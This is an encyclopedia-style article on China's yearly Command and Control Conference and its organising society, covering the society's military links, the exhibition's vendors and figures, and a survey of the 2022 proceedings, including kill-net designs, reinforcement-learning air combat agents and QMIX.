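# The China Command and Control Conference of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control

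## The institute and its yearly conference

The China Command and Control Conference (中国指挥控制大会) is the yearly meeting of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a national learned society founded in 2012. It takes place in Beijing and combines invited speeches, peer-reviewed papers and an exhibition of military technology. The authors include university researchers and members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In English the conference is usually called the "China Conference on Command and Control", or "C2 China", because Springer publishes its papers under those names.

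Those papers are the main reason anyone outside China follows the conference. Papers by PLA authors give each author's name, unit and city, so readers abroad can work out which parts of the armed forces are working on which problems. In *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) listed four papers from the Chinese-language proceedings of the May 2025 conference, which exist alongside the English volumes. Three have authors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and are about drones and command systems in the war in Ukraine. Li Zhiqiang and three co-authors end their abstract on drone command by recommending the Ukrainian experience as a reference for the PLA's future operations. The fourth paper, on intercepting hypersonic missiles, is by five authors at Unit 63610 in Korla, Xinjiang. The PLA publicly identifies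 many of its units only by such numbers.

### Command and control, and the PLA's stages of warfare

Command and control is how commanders learn what is happening, decide what to do, give orders and check the results, together with the people and systems they need to do this. In a flood, for example, river gauges show the water rising, a headquarters works out which towns it will reach and when, and an official decides to evacuate two of them. Orders go out to the police, the fire brigade and the bus depots. Reports come back on whether the roads were open and the people left, and the cycle starts again. The sequence is much the same when a radar replaces the gauges and a missile battery replaces the buses.

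CICC defines the field this broadly. Zhang (2016), in *中国首部《指挥与控制学科发展报告》发布 周献中教授介绍报告内容*, covered the launch of the institute's first survey of the discipline for China News Service. The survey's definition includes the same steps as the flood example: gathering intelligence, processing it, analysing and deciding, drafting and sending orders, then monitoring how people carry them out. Zhou Xianzhong, a Nanjing University professor who helped lead the writing, presented "joint military and civilian use" (军民共用) as a feature of the discipline. His examples outside combat included disaster relief, firefighting, air traffic control and factory scheduling. This helps explain why the conference's list of topics includes smart cities and supply chains as well as special operations and data links. A paper on dispatching ambulances is within the conference's scope, so a paper's inclusion in the proceedings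 does not show that it is about weapons.

Two Chinese military terms come up constantly: informatization (信息化) and intelligentization (智能化). In Chinese doctrine, they follow mechanization as the second and third phases of modernising the armed forces, though the phases often overlap, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Informatized warfare relies on networks, sensors and shared data. CSET dates China's focus on preparing for it to 2013, when Xi Jinping came to power, and lists better command and control, precision strikes and the use of space, cyber and electromagnetic capabilities among the aims. The PLA expects intelligentized warfare to come next, with artificial intelligence shaping sensing, decisions and weapons.

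During a flood, officials in an informatized headquarters can see every gauge reading on one screen, and they decide which towns to evacuate. In an intelligentized headquarters, software does some of the judging by forecasting the water's path, ranking the evacuation plans and perhaps dispatching some of the boats itself.

Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, traces the PLA's move from "command automation" to the use of AI in command. Automation began with a pilot project in the missile force in 1973, on a decision by Premier Zhou Enlai, and spread through the other forces after 1978. The early systems worked but could not share information across the services, so in the early 2000s the PLA turned to common standards and a joint "integrated command platform". In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go,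 and PLA writers began to debate how AI would change command. From 2017 national plans explicitly backed AI for command decisions. Kania says that combining human and machine judgement is a major focus of China's command and control discipline, the field CICC exists to serve.

The older stage is still far from complete. In May 2025, the month of the thirteenth conference, the *PLA Daily* ran a series on data in warfare, which Morris and colleagues summarised. Its writers complained of incompatible hardware and software, data isolated in separate systems, and officers who still rely on intuition. A conference paper with "intelligentized" in its title usually concerns a kind of war the PLA is preparing for, while many of its units are still trying to connect their databases.

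### What CICC is

Most public information about CICC's status comes from a description of the institute in a listing for the 2025 proceedings on the bookselling site AbeBooks. According to it, CICC was founded on 16 September 2012 and is the only national-level academic society in its field. CICC is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which oversees China's non-profit associations, and works under the direct leadership of the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies. It can nominate candidates for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose memberships are the top honours in Chinese research. In 2018 it received a 4A rating, the second-highest grade, in the ministry's assessment of national associations.

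On 23 September 2025 the institute had 14,000 individual members and 229 institutional members. A council of 146 directors heads its 57 branches, which comprise 47 technical committees and 10 working committees. CICC publishes the *Journal of Command and Control* (指挥与控制学报) and a newsletter, and presents the CICC Science and Technology Awards. It is large for a thirteen-year-old society, although the figures are its own and membership is a poor measure of how many people take part.

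CICC is formally a civilian association, and nothing in its published status places it under military command. However, it has readily visible connections to the armed forces through people, publications and shared events.

Descriptions of the institute's purpose vary. Jufair's *14th China (Beijing) Command and Control Conference*, a trade-fair listing for would-be exhibitors, includes a profile of the institute that ends with the causes it serves, among them "national defense construction" and "military transformation". The description attached to the 2025 proceedings has almost the same sentence, which lists economic development, social progress, culture and security but omits those two items. Someone may have cut them for foreign readers, or the two texts may descend from different drafts. Either way, someone who knows CICC only from the English volumes will have read a milder description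 of its purpose.

Authors' affiliations are better evidence of CICC's military ties than mission statements. Kania cites a 2024 article in CICC's journal about command by teams of AI agents. Its authors work at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, Army Engineering University and National Defense University. Together with the conference papers from numbered units, the article shows that serving military institutions treat CICC's outlets as an ordinary place to publish.

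The exhibition is the clearest sign of industry's involvement. *China Holds Its Sixth Military Expo in Beijing*, the Indian think tank CCAS's digest of a *China Daily* report, names CICC as a host and lists the Northern Information Control Research Institute and the Third Academy of the state missile-maker CASIC among the exhibitors.

University academics also hold posts in the institute. Besides Zhou at Nanjing, there is an academic at Xi'an Jiaotong University whose staff page lists the post of deputy director-general of CICC's youth committee and a seat on its committee for swarm intelligence and cooperative control. The page also lists senior membership of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. In 2017 the institute issued a notice for a meeting in Harbin on predicting and controlling the electromagnetic environment. One of its technical committees organised the meeting with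 a state key laboratory. The other hosts included Harbin Engineering University and a laboratory of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons.

### The editions so far

The conference is firmly documented only from 2022 on. The tenth edition met on 7–9 July 2022, according to the library record of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control's *Proceedings of 2022 10th China Conference on Command and Control* (2022). The eleventh met on 24–25 October 2023, according to both AbeBooks and the record of the institute's *Proceedings of 2023 11th China Conference on Command and Control* (2024). The twelfth met on 17–18 May 2024, according to the catalogue entry for *Proceedings of 2024 12th China Conference on Command and Control Volume I* (2024), and the thirteenth followed on 15–17 May 2025. An advance listing, cntoolbox's *10th China (Beijing) Military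 Intelligent Technology Equipment Expo*, gives the thirteenth's venue as the China National Convention Center near the Olympic park.

In each of these cases, adding 2012 to the edition's number gives the year. If that always held, the first conference took place in 2013, the year after CICC's founding, but no direct evidence supports the pattern for any edition before the eighth.

The eighth conference is only partly documented. CCAS reports that it ran alongside the sixth exhibition, which opened in Beijing on 22 September, but doesn't give the year. The conference's numbering points to 2020. So does the exhibition's, since cntoolbox dates the first exhibition to 2015 and a yearly event would have reached its sixth edition in 2020. The tenth exhibition coincided with the thirteenth conference, so at least one conference in between must have had no exhibition. For 2021, Jufair lists exhibitors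 under the conference's name but gives no date or edition number.

| Edition | Date | Venue | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–7th | 2013–2019, if yearly | Unknown | Undocumented; years inferred from the numbering |
| 8th | From 22 September, apparently 2020 | Beijing | News digest without a year |
| 9th | 2021, if yearly | Unknown | Exhibitor list for 2021 only |
| 10th | 7–9 July 2022 | Beijing | Published proceedings |
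| 11th | 24–25 October 2023 | Beijing | Published proceedings |
| 12th | 17–18 May 2024 | Beijing | Published proceedings |
| 13th | 15–17 May 2025 | China National Convention Center, Beijing | Published proceedings; venue from an advance listing |
| 14th | 14–16 May 2026 | China National Convention Center, Beijing | Advance listings only |

The fourteenth conference needs the most care because neither source for it confirms that it took place. Jufair and cntoolbox's *14th China Command and Control Conference* give the same dates and hall, which suggests that the plan was real. But both are promotional listings, Jufair warns its customers that times and places may change, and neither describes the event itself.

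### What authors may publish

The 2017 Harbin notice required papers to be unpublished and free of state and military secrets. Each author also had to submit a certificate of secrecy review from their employer. A weapons laboratory therefore had to clear its employees' papers before submission, and a PLA unit would have done the same for its members.

This rule was for a different CICC meeting, and the conference's own calls for papers may have worded things differently. But there is good reason to expect a similar rule in Beijing, because the same society runs both events and the authors come from the same kinds of employer. The Harbin organisers also promised to recommend papers to several journals, including CICC's main publication, so papers screened under this rule could appear there.

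If the Beijing papers pass through a comparable check, their contents show what authors may publish, which need not match what the PLA fields. A subject's absence from the proceedings is very weak evidence that nobody is working on it, because a reviewer would be quickest to hold back the most advanced work. A paper on a subject shows that someone has thought about it and that an employer saw no harm in releasing the result, but not that any unit has the system. The check probably also affects which topics authors choose. Three of the four papers that Morris and colleagues picked out are about Ukraine, and a PLA author can write about other countries' drones from foreign news reports without disclosing Chinese secrets.

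Specialists disagree somewhat on how much the open record hides. Kania, looking at what Chinese companies display and advertise, judges that actual development and experimentation almost certainly go further. INDSR's *2025 中共政軍發展評估報告* (2025), the yearly assessment of China from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, is more cautious. It names command and control as one of the two most important uses of AI that China's civil-military programme is pursuing, and acknowledges that the PLA already has some working applications in areas such as intelligence gathering and communications networks. But it concludes that outsiders cannot see how far the PLA has come overall. The complaints in the *PLA Daily* are a reason not to assume that whatever is hidden is impressive.

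Military data in China is highly secret and specialised, and ordinary private companies cannot easily obtain, store or use it, so INDSR also asks whether military AI trained under these limits will be reliable. Civilian university teams presumably face much the same barrier. A team without real radar tracks or orders has to test its method on simulations or public datasets, and a high score there is poor evidence of how the method would perform with a live sensor and an enemy trying to fool it.

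## Invited speakers and the military technology exhibition

Springer's volumes contain the papers, but there is very little public record of the speeches. For 2026, the organisers announced one large conference, 17 themed forums and more than 130 expert talks, according to *AI, drone tech take center stage at China military intelligent technology expo* (2026), an opening-day report in the state newspaper Global Times. The report confirms that the exhibition opened on 14 May, as advance listings had stated, and the large conference is presumably the fourteenth. But it names none of the experts. cntoolbox advertised keynote speeches for the same event without naming a speaker, and CCAS names none for the eighth conference. These accounts don't show who gave the invited speeches at any of the fourteen editions, or what they argued.

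### Themes and talks

One recorded conference theme concerns secure computing, not AI. Jufair's 2026 listing, *China (Beijing) Command and Control Conference*, gives the theme as "autonomous and controllable, secure and trustworthy, efficient and usable", but doesn't tie it to a year. "Autonomous and controllable" (自主可控) is the usual Chinese phrase for systems that run on domestic chips and software, which a foreign supplier cannot cut off. The same passage mentions "mass entrepreneurship and innovation", a slogan that Premier Li Keqiang began promoting in 2014, so the text was probably written in the mid-2010s and copied since.

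AI was nonetheless on the institute's agenda by then. In *Battlefield Singularity*, an earlier study for the Center for a New American Security, Kania (2017) wrote that CICC's conferences and publications had focused on intelligentized command and control for several years. "Conferences" could mean any of the institute's meetings. According to Zhang, one such meeting, the Second Intelligent Command and Control Forum (第二届智能指挥与控制论坛), was held in Beijing on 6 July 2016.

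Zhou Xianzhong's presentation of the discipline survey at that forum is the closest thing to a reported speech, although Zhang does not connect the forum with the yearly conference. Southern China was flooding at the time, and reporters asked about rescue work. Experts who had helped write the survey answered that emergency command has four parts: assessing and preventing risks, monitoring and warning, the rescue itself, and support. They judged in the survey that some of China's monitoring of single hazards was close to the best abroad, but that warning across several kinds of hazard had only just begun. The forum had "intelligent" in its name, but its discussion with the press was about flood warnings, which is a reason not to infer much from the titles of the 17 forums in 2026, even if they become public.

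According to Kania, Dai Hao chaired the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC) in 2016 and was also a researcher at the PLA's 61st Research Institute, which took a leading part in developing the integrated command platform. Major General Li Deyi, an expert in AI and command automation at the same research institute, was also involved with CICC. Kania does not report that either man spoke at the conference, though both would be natural choices for a keynote.

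In materials for the 2026 event given to Global Times, the organisers wrote that AI and unmanned systems were reshaping warfare, and that the event would focus on military intelligentization and on combining technological with industrial innovation. This is the closest equivalent to a theme for that year. The contrast with the older slogan about trustworthy computers is consistent with a move toward AI. But the older slogan is undated and the 2026 text is a press handout about the exhibition, so comparing them cannot establish when the move happened or whether the speakers followed it.

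### The sixth exhibition

The exhibition is easier to trace than the speeches because companies want publicity. Its sixth edition ran alongside the eighth conference, apparently in 2020. CCAS names the China Association for Science and Technology as organiser, with CICC and the company Beijing Insight Future Exhibition as hosts. CICC and Insight Future have since added a sister event in Nanjing. CNToolbox's *2026 Second China (Nanjing) Military Intelligent Technology Equipment Expo* dates the Nanjing event's second edition to 11–13 September 2026.

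The sixth exhibition's stated purpose was to display new military technology and give researchers, companies and users a place to meet. The organisers also wanted to guide research institutes and high-tech companies, and help make the armed forces more informatized and intelligentized.

More than 100 companies took part. State exhibitors included the Northern Information Control Research Institute, CASIC's Third Academy and the 706 Institute, which builds computers for the missile and space industry. The digest also lists "China Electric Rice", almost certainly a machine translation of 中电莱斯 (莱斯 is also the Chinese name of Rice University), a maker of command and air traffic control systems in the state electronics group CETC. Other exhibitors included Zhongke Star Atlas, which works with satellite imagery, the network equipment maker Unigroup Hengyue, the communications company Jiaxun Feihong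 and the antivirus company Wuhan Antiy.

Their products covered most of the command cycle and included drones that both watch and strike, command information systems, air traffic management, combat simulators for training, and equipment for battlefield support. The exhibition also featured "autonomous controllable" technology, in line with the conference's old theme. None of the product types that CCAS lists is specifically AI, although the exhibition has the word "intelligent" in its name.

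### What was on sale in 2026

Jufair sorts the products for 2026 into ten categories. The first two are command systems and decision support, which includes map systems, situational awareness displays and decision-making software. Two more cover control-room equipment, such as consoles and large screens, and military electronics, such as radar, navigation and jamming. "Intelligent technologies" includes AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and smart terminals. Unmanned combat includes surface and underwater vehicles, special robots, armed reconnaissance drones and counter-drone equipment.

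The remaining four categories are ammunition and missiles, vehicles, simulation and training, and general support. Jufair's examples include missile seekers, armoured command vehicles, electronic sand tables, pontoon bridges and mine-clearing gear. The exhibition therefore covers much more than command and control, even by CICC's broad definition.

The PLA and the institute have long been interested in simulation and wargaming. Kania explains that the PLA uses computerised wargames partly to make up for its lack of combat experience. In 2017 Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University was studying how to put AI into these games, including an artificial "Blue Force", the PLA's name for the side that plays the enemy. That September the institute sponsored a national wargaming final at the university's Joint Operations College. An AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat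 top human teams 7–1. A scored public match is better evidence of what a system can do than a sales brochure, but it is limited because real wars don't follow a wargame's fixed rules.

Product lists for the exhibition may lag behind what companies show there. cntoolbox's listing for 2025 has fourteen product groups, from quantum communications to rugged laptops, but none for AI, although companies at that exhibition were selling large language models to the military. By 2026 the organisers had given "artificial intelligence and large models" one of the ten themed zones, according to Global Times. Its reporters also saw humanoid robots, and noticed more companies in emerging technologies than at exhibitions that centre on conventional weapons.

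### How large it is

The two advance listings for 2026 differ by a factor of two or more on every measure, and the figures the organisers released on the opening day do not fully match either listing.

| Source for 2026 | Floor area | Exhibitors | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| cntoolbox, advance listing | 50,000 m² | Over 500 | Over 10,000 |
| Jufair, trade listing | 22,000 m² | 248 | 30,000 |
| Organisers, in Global Times | 50,000 m² | Over 550 | Over 15,000 on the first day; over 50,000 expected in total |

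Jufair's numbers for 2026 probably describe an earlier, typical edition. According to cntoolbox's 2025 listing, the nine previous exhibitions covered a total of 200,000 square metres and drew over 2,300 companies and over 240,000 visitors. That averages about 22,000 square metres, 256 companies and 27,000 visitors per exhibition, very close to Jufair's numbers. Jufair's list of 254 exhibitors for 2021 is also close to this average.

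The figures from cntoolbox also have problems. Below its headline numbers for 2026, it promises more than 1,200 companies and tens of thousands of visitors.

The organisers' figures are therefore the best available for 2026, though their attendance figures call for some caution. Three days at the opening day's rate would bring about 45,000 people, so attendance would have to rise on the later days to reach the forecast of 50,000. The organisers presented 2026 as a new high in scale, but cntoolbox had advertised 60,000 attendees for 2025, so either 2025 attendance fell short of that forecast or the 2026 record was not for attendance.

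The number of exhibitors is more believable, since Global Times also reports more than 500 for 2025. This makes the exhibition large for its kind. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reports in *国防电子展在京亮相，近300家展商亮出“硬核”装备* (2026) that a different defence electronics exhibition at the same convention centre drew nearly 300 exhibitors in September 2026.

According to cntoolbox, there were nine exhibitions from 2015 to 2024, which also suggests that the gap in the numbering was a single year. If the event on Jufair's 2021 list took place, the gap fell between 2022 and 2024.

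### Who comes to buy

The exhibition brings together buyers and suppliers who would otherwise have trouble finding each other. cntoolbox told would-be exhibitors for 2026 to expect representatives of the government, the military, the armed police, public security and civil defence, as well as the state aerospace, aviation, weapons, shipbuilding and electronics groups. Some state groups are both potential customers and exhibitors. The Second and Third Academies of CASIC, a missile-maker, were due to exhibit alongside Loongson, which designs Chinese processors, and the simulation company Huaru. Jufair's 2021 list also includes a maker of waterproof plastic cases and a maker of small motors. Companies like these could supply parts to a state group without dealing with the PLA directly.

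Private companies have had good reason to want introductions to the PLA. Kania wrote in 2017 that the PLA had tended to buy from the state defence industry and that private companies had struggled to meet its standards. The national policy of military-civil fusion (军民融合) aims to remove such obstacles so that the armed forces can use civilian technology.

The 2025 exhibition was open to the Chinese public but closed to foreigners, and military officers attended in plain clothes, according to The Star's *How could China's military use AI?* (2025), republished from the *South China Morning Post*. The state news agency Xinhua described one of the exhibition's functions as "application matching", which in practice means introducing people with a military problem to companies offering solutions.

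### What exhibitors claim and what the PLA has bought

At the 2025 exhibition, a sales representative for the Beijing start-up EverReach AI said that the company had supplied the military "for years" and that the PLA was already using its system for daily flight training, The Star reported. The system learns from each training session, including the weather and the pilot's habits, and then suggests actions. EverReach illustrated it with a flight map of an area near the Taiwan Strait, but the representative would not confirm that anyone had used it there. The company also offered an assistant for commanders. Both products run on a language model that EverReach developed from open-source models, and the company said it had improved its products with a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek.

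Utenet, a company in Xiamen, advertised a military decision-making model for more than 70 uses, including combat command and the coordination of unmanned systems. The company said on its website that an unnamed defence academic institution had used its simulation system to train commanders in strategy. Another of its products gathers foreign defence intelligence by analysing articles from American defence magazines.

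GoLaxy, which has ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, demonstrated a system that collected and analysed social media posts about that month's conflict between India and Pakistan. The company names users, and the two that The Star mentions are the police ministry and the Communist Party's anti-corruption watchdog, neither of which is part of the PLA.

At the 2026 exhibition, Chicheng of Hangzhou showed a cabinet, fitted with a screen, that runs language models locally. This would suit a military network with no connection to outside servers. The machine suggests maintenance, drafts repair plans and trains operators. Guo Bin, a director at the company, told Global Times that with more training it could also help with decisions and intelligence analysis. Global Times did not mention any military customer.

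The sellers are the source for all of these claims. Neither newspaper reports a contract for any of the products or names a PLA unit that uses them. EverReach's claim may well be true, since a company has little to gain from inventing a military customer in front of so many officers. But "using" could mean anything from a trial at one airbase to routine service across the air force.

Kania gives firmer evidence for other companies. The speech-recognition company iFlytek received a licence in 2014 to do business with the PLA, although this does not establish that it made any sales. The PLA's former General Armaments Department did use Hikvision's video surveillance technology to record and analyse training exercises. However, Hikvision's owner is a CETC research institute, so this is hardly an example of the PLA buying from an independent start-up.

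In early 2016 CICC also signed a strategic cooperation agreement with Sugon, a maker of high-performance computers that grew out of a state research programme. Dai Hao said the partnership would help move China's military command information systems to the cloud and make them more intelligent. Dai also worked at a PLA institute that develops command systems, so Sugon was dealing with someone close to the eventual users, though its agreement was with a learned society and was not a purchase order from the PLA.

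Companies that sell AI for commanders also face competition from inside the armed forces. Liu Zhong's team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had been working since 2006 to make command systems more intelligent. By December 2015 it had finished a new system, which some units had received at least experimentally. Kania could not determine how much AI the system contained.

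## What the 2022 papers were about

Little is recorded about the speakers and sellers, but the papers from the tenth conference, in July 2022, are easy to survey. The institute's English volume contains 82 of them on 932 pages. Their topics range from spotting grenades in photographs to radio links over the South China Sea. More than half look like conventional engineering, with no sign of AI in the title.

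### Sorting the titles

In the counts below, a paper comes under unmanned systems if its title names a drone, robot or other uncrewed vehicle, whatever else the title mentions. The other papers are grouped by the task their titles describe. Five fit none of the main groups: three on text processing, one on web services and one on Chinese and American futures markets.

| Group | Typical task | Titles | Name a machine-learning method | Conventional engineering |
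|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and image recognition | Detecting or identifying things from signals and images | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Networks and communications | Routing, covert links, network faults | 19 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluation and theory | Assessing or modelling whole systems, reviews | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Decision-making and wargaming | Planning, scheduling, combat agents | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Unmanned systems | Routes, formations, assigning tasks | 8 | 0 | 7 |
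| Other | Text, web services, finance | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 82 | 16 | 44 |

A title counts as machine learning only if it names a learning method or a model, such as reinforcement learning or the object detector YOLO. This leaves 22 titles in neither column. Eight use the words "artificial intelligence" or "intelligent" without naming a method. Ten describe tasks for which engineers now usually use machine learning, such as finding vehicles in aerial images. The last four are not about engineering, including a review of American psychological warfare by Zhou and colleagues. If the first 18 all involved machine learning, its share of the volume would rise from a fifth to about two fifths. Another reader would classify a few titles differently, but probably not enough to change the overall pattern.

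Most of the machine learning is in the papers on sensing, which use it to interpret radar and satellite images. No learning method appears in the titles of the eight papers on unmanned systems. One of the eight uses particle swarm optimisation, a search technique from the 1990s, to assign tasks to drones, and another is about steering drones off course with false GPS signals.

Library catalogues file the volume under the institute's Chinese name, as Zhongguo zhi hui yu kong zhi xue hui (2022). Their summary of the conference's official topics lists 5G, virtual reality, "intelligent military camp technology" and intelligent air traffic control, but no paper's title mentions any of the four. The list probably comes from a call for papers.

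### Two papers of ordinary engineering

A free sample of the volume contains the first two papers in full and the start of a third. It lists the other 79 by title, authors and page numbers, from which a reader can identify the problem and often the method, but not the result.

One of the complete papers is about sonar. Yang Lili and two colleagues at Dalian University work on beamforming, which means combining the signals from a row of underwater microphones to pick up sound from one direction. A longer row separates directions better but costs more, so the researchers combine echoes that a moving ship receives at successive positions to imitate a longer row. They also adjust the weight of each microphone automatically to suppress interference, and average over overlapping sections of the row to separate signals of the same frequency.

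They tested this in a simulation with a wanted signal straight ahead and interference from 30 degrees on either side. The virtual lengthening narrowed the beam. When one source of interference had the same frequency as the wanted signal, the method found all three signals with averaging but only two without it. The averaging made the peaks less sharp. The paper reports no trial at sea.

The third paper, by Song Qingping and Yu Yue of the Beijing Institute of Control and Electronic Technology, has "multi-domain command and control" in its title but is about how a receiver can follow the frequency of a weak radio signal when sender and receiver are moving fast relative to each other. In simulation, their simplified version of a known filter makes much smaller errors than the standard version and needs less computing than the full adaptive one. Eight titles in the volume contain "multi-domain"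 or "joint all-domain", terms familiar from American military concepts, but this paper shows that such terms may be a poor guide to a paper's content.

### Kill chains and kill nets

The opening paper, by Yin Chun-xia and Chu Tao of the First Aircraft Institute of AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, is more openly about weapons. It covers fire control for drones, meaning the systems that aim and release weapons. It traces the idea of fire control through American documents, from a 1944 US Navy text to the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to checking what the strike did (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess).

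A chain fails if any link fails. If one drone finds targets, a second relays the data and a third carries the missile, shooting down the relay stops the attack. In a kill net with two drones for each job, all able to communicate with one another, there are eight possible paths from sensor to missile, and losing one relay leaves four. Yin and Chu's version also includes a crewed stealth aircraft, an electronic warfare drone and cruise missiles, and it forms for each mission from whichever units are in reach.

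The paper's scenario is an attack on temporary fortifications behind enemy radars and air defences. A ground station combines reports from drones, satellites and intelligence posts, plans the least dangerous route and matches missiles to targets. After the strike, the drones send back pictures so staff can decide whether to strike again. The paper also proposes building weapon software in small modules, so that a new missile can be added as a module without rewriting the system.

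The paper is a design proposal with no experiment. Yin and Chu list its unsolved problems, including how a drone can reliably confirm a target and how to control the launch. Two other titles in the volume concern kill chains. One is about building resilient chains by mathematical optimisation, and the other is about using the chain to analyse combat capability across domains.

### An agent for air combat

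Mao Yiming and four co-authors contributed "Construction Method of Air Combat Agent Based on Reinforcement Learning". An agent is a program that chooses actions, and reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error, using a score that rewards good outcomes. Two of the co-authors, Li Qingwei and He Jiafan, had already written about layered decision-making in air combat for the eighth conference. The proceedings of that conference are dated 2020, which confirms the year inferred from its numbering.

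In a typical set-up, the agent receives the positions and speeds of both aircraft at each moment and chooses whether to turn, climb, accelerate or fire. It might earn 100 points for shooting down the opponent, lose 100 for being shot down and lose 5 for each wasted missile. At first it acts more or less at random, but over many simulated fights it becomes more likely to take actions that tend to precede high scores. The designer has to choose the points carefully, because if the penalty for a wasted missile is too large, the agent may learn never to fire.

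This line of research has continued at other Chinese institutions. Li, Liu and Gao, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, work on teams of crewless combat aircraft that fight beyond visual range. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), they argue that existing methods explore too few possibilities in such fights. Moving from simulators to real aircraft is also still hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) lists this among the field's persistent problems, along with large numbers of aircraft, unequal sides and the computing power needed for training.

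An agent that only works in a simulator can still be useful for training pilots. Tate's article for the defence publisher Janes, *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, describes a *PLA Daily* report about Fang Guoyu, an experienced air force pilot who flew in a simulator against an AI-driven opponent and could beat it at first. For this use, the agent has to be a good training opponent, which is much easier than flying a real fighter in combat.

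### QMIX and the tactical wargame

Training several units to cooperate is harder, because a team usually receives one score for everything its members did. Jiang Chaoyuan and five co-authors address this in "Improved QMIXs for Multi-entity Asynchronous Cooperative Learning in Tactical Wargame". They build on a method that *QMIX* (2018) introduced and tested on small battles in the video game StarCraft II.

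In QMIX, each agent scores its possible actions from its own observations. During training, a mixing function combines the scores of the chosen actions into one team score. Raising an agent's score must never lower the team's. For two agents with scores Q₁ and Q₂ and a team score Q_tot, this means ∂Q_tot/∂Q₁ ≥ 0 and ∂Q_tot/∂Q₂ ≥ 0.

Suppose a tank's scores are 5 for "advance" and 2 for "hold", and a drone's are 4 for "scout" and 1 for "return". The team's score is twice the tank's plus the drone's.

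| Tank | Drone | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Advance (5) | Scout (4) | 2 × 5 + 4 = 14 |
| Advance (5) | Return (1) | 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 |
| Hold (2) | Scout (4) | 2 × 2 + 4 = 8 |
| Hold (2) | Return (1) | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 |

The rule guarantees that, whatever the numbers, the best combination for the team is the one in which each unit picks its own best action. If the pair then advances and scouts but the result is worth only 10, the prediction of 14 was too high, and training lowers both scores. It lowers the tank's score more because that score counts double. In the real method, the mixing function is a neural network whose weights change with the overall situation but never become negative.

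After training, the units no longer need the mixing function. The tank and the drone each pick the action with their own highest score, and together those actions give the highest team score. With five units and ten actions each, this means checking 50 individual scores instead of having a central computer compare 100,000 joint choices. It also suits a battlefield where the enemy jams radios.

Because of this rule, QMIX cannot represent some games correctly. Suppose two units gain 10 points if both attack, lose 6 if only one does and score 0 if both hold. Each unit should attack only if the other does, so no fixed ranking of its actions fits both cases. Researchers later built weighted versions of QMIX that handle such problems better.

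The word "asynchronous" in Jiang and colleagues' title refers to another difficulty, which is that units in a wargame finish their actions at different times. A tank may still be driving to its next position when the drone is ready for a new order, so it is unclear which decisions earned the team's score. In the standard StarCraft tests, all units act in step. *The Partially Observable Asynchronous Multi-Agent Cooperation Challenge* (2021) introduced a wargame-based test for this problem about seven months before the conference, so Jiang and colleagues were working on a recognised research question. Their plural "QMIXs" suggests that they tried more than one variant.

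QMIX is still a common point of comparison. Hu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Starcraft*, treats it as one of two mainstream approaches and reports that it won 96.9% of StarCraft battles with equal sides. This win rate is weak evidence of how QMIX would perform in wargames. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, point out that wargames have unequal sides, randomness closer to that of real combat and high-risk decisions.

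### Measuring command with the OODA loop

Zhang Zheng's paper, "Effectiveness Evaluation of Intelligent Operational Command Based on OODA Loop", addresses whether intelligent command software improves command. The OODA loop divides a decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, trace the loop to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist, and note that military thinkers have long linked advantage to going through these steps faster and more skilfully than the enemy.

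A later Chinese study, *Operational Effectiveness Evaluation of Networked Air Defense System Based on OODA Loop* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), shows how this type of evaluation works. The researchers first questioned experts in repeated rounds to choose the indicators, then weighted the indicators using a standard procedure that compares them in pairs. They used a further model to turn imprecise judgements into an overall grade, and tried it on an example. Most of them work at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, and one also belongs to a numbered PLA unit in Inner Mongolia.

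The weights can determine which system scores higher. If system A gets 9, 6, 5 and 7 out of 10 for the four steps and system B gets 6, 7, 8 and 6, weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give both a score of 6.8. If the experts move a tenth of the total weight from deciding to observing, A rises to 7.2 and B falls to 6.6. An evaluation like this records expert opinion, and it can't replace a trial in which two headquarters face the same enemy, one with the software and one without.

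### AI for staff work and awareness

Two of the papers on AI in command are conceptual. One is "Application Prospects of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Joint All-Domain Command and Control", by Chen Tao and four co-authors. "Joint All-Domain Command and Control" is the Pentagon's name for its effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. A paper about "prospects" surveys possible uses, so it is weak evidence that anyone has built such systems.

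Wang Heng, Li Tingting and Rao Jiaren wrote "New Interpretation of Battlefield Situation Awareness in the Era of Artificial Intelligence". Situation awareness means knowing what forces are where, what they are doing and what they will probably do next. *Artificial intelligence technology in battlefield situation awareness* (2022), written by an author at the Early Warning Academy in Wuhan and published in the proceedings of a symposium on vehicle emissions, puts the volume of data first among the difficulties. Li and Rao also have a more concrete paper in the conference volume, with Meng Xiangxia, on using targets' movements to recognise which ones belong to the same formation. A commander can understand a screen of forty dots much more easily once software has sorted them into four groups.

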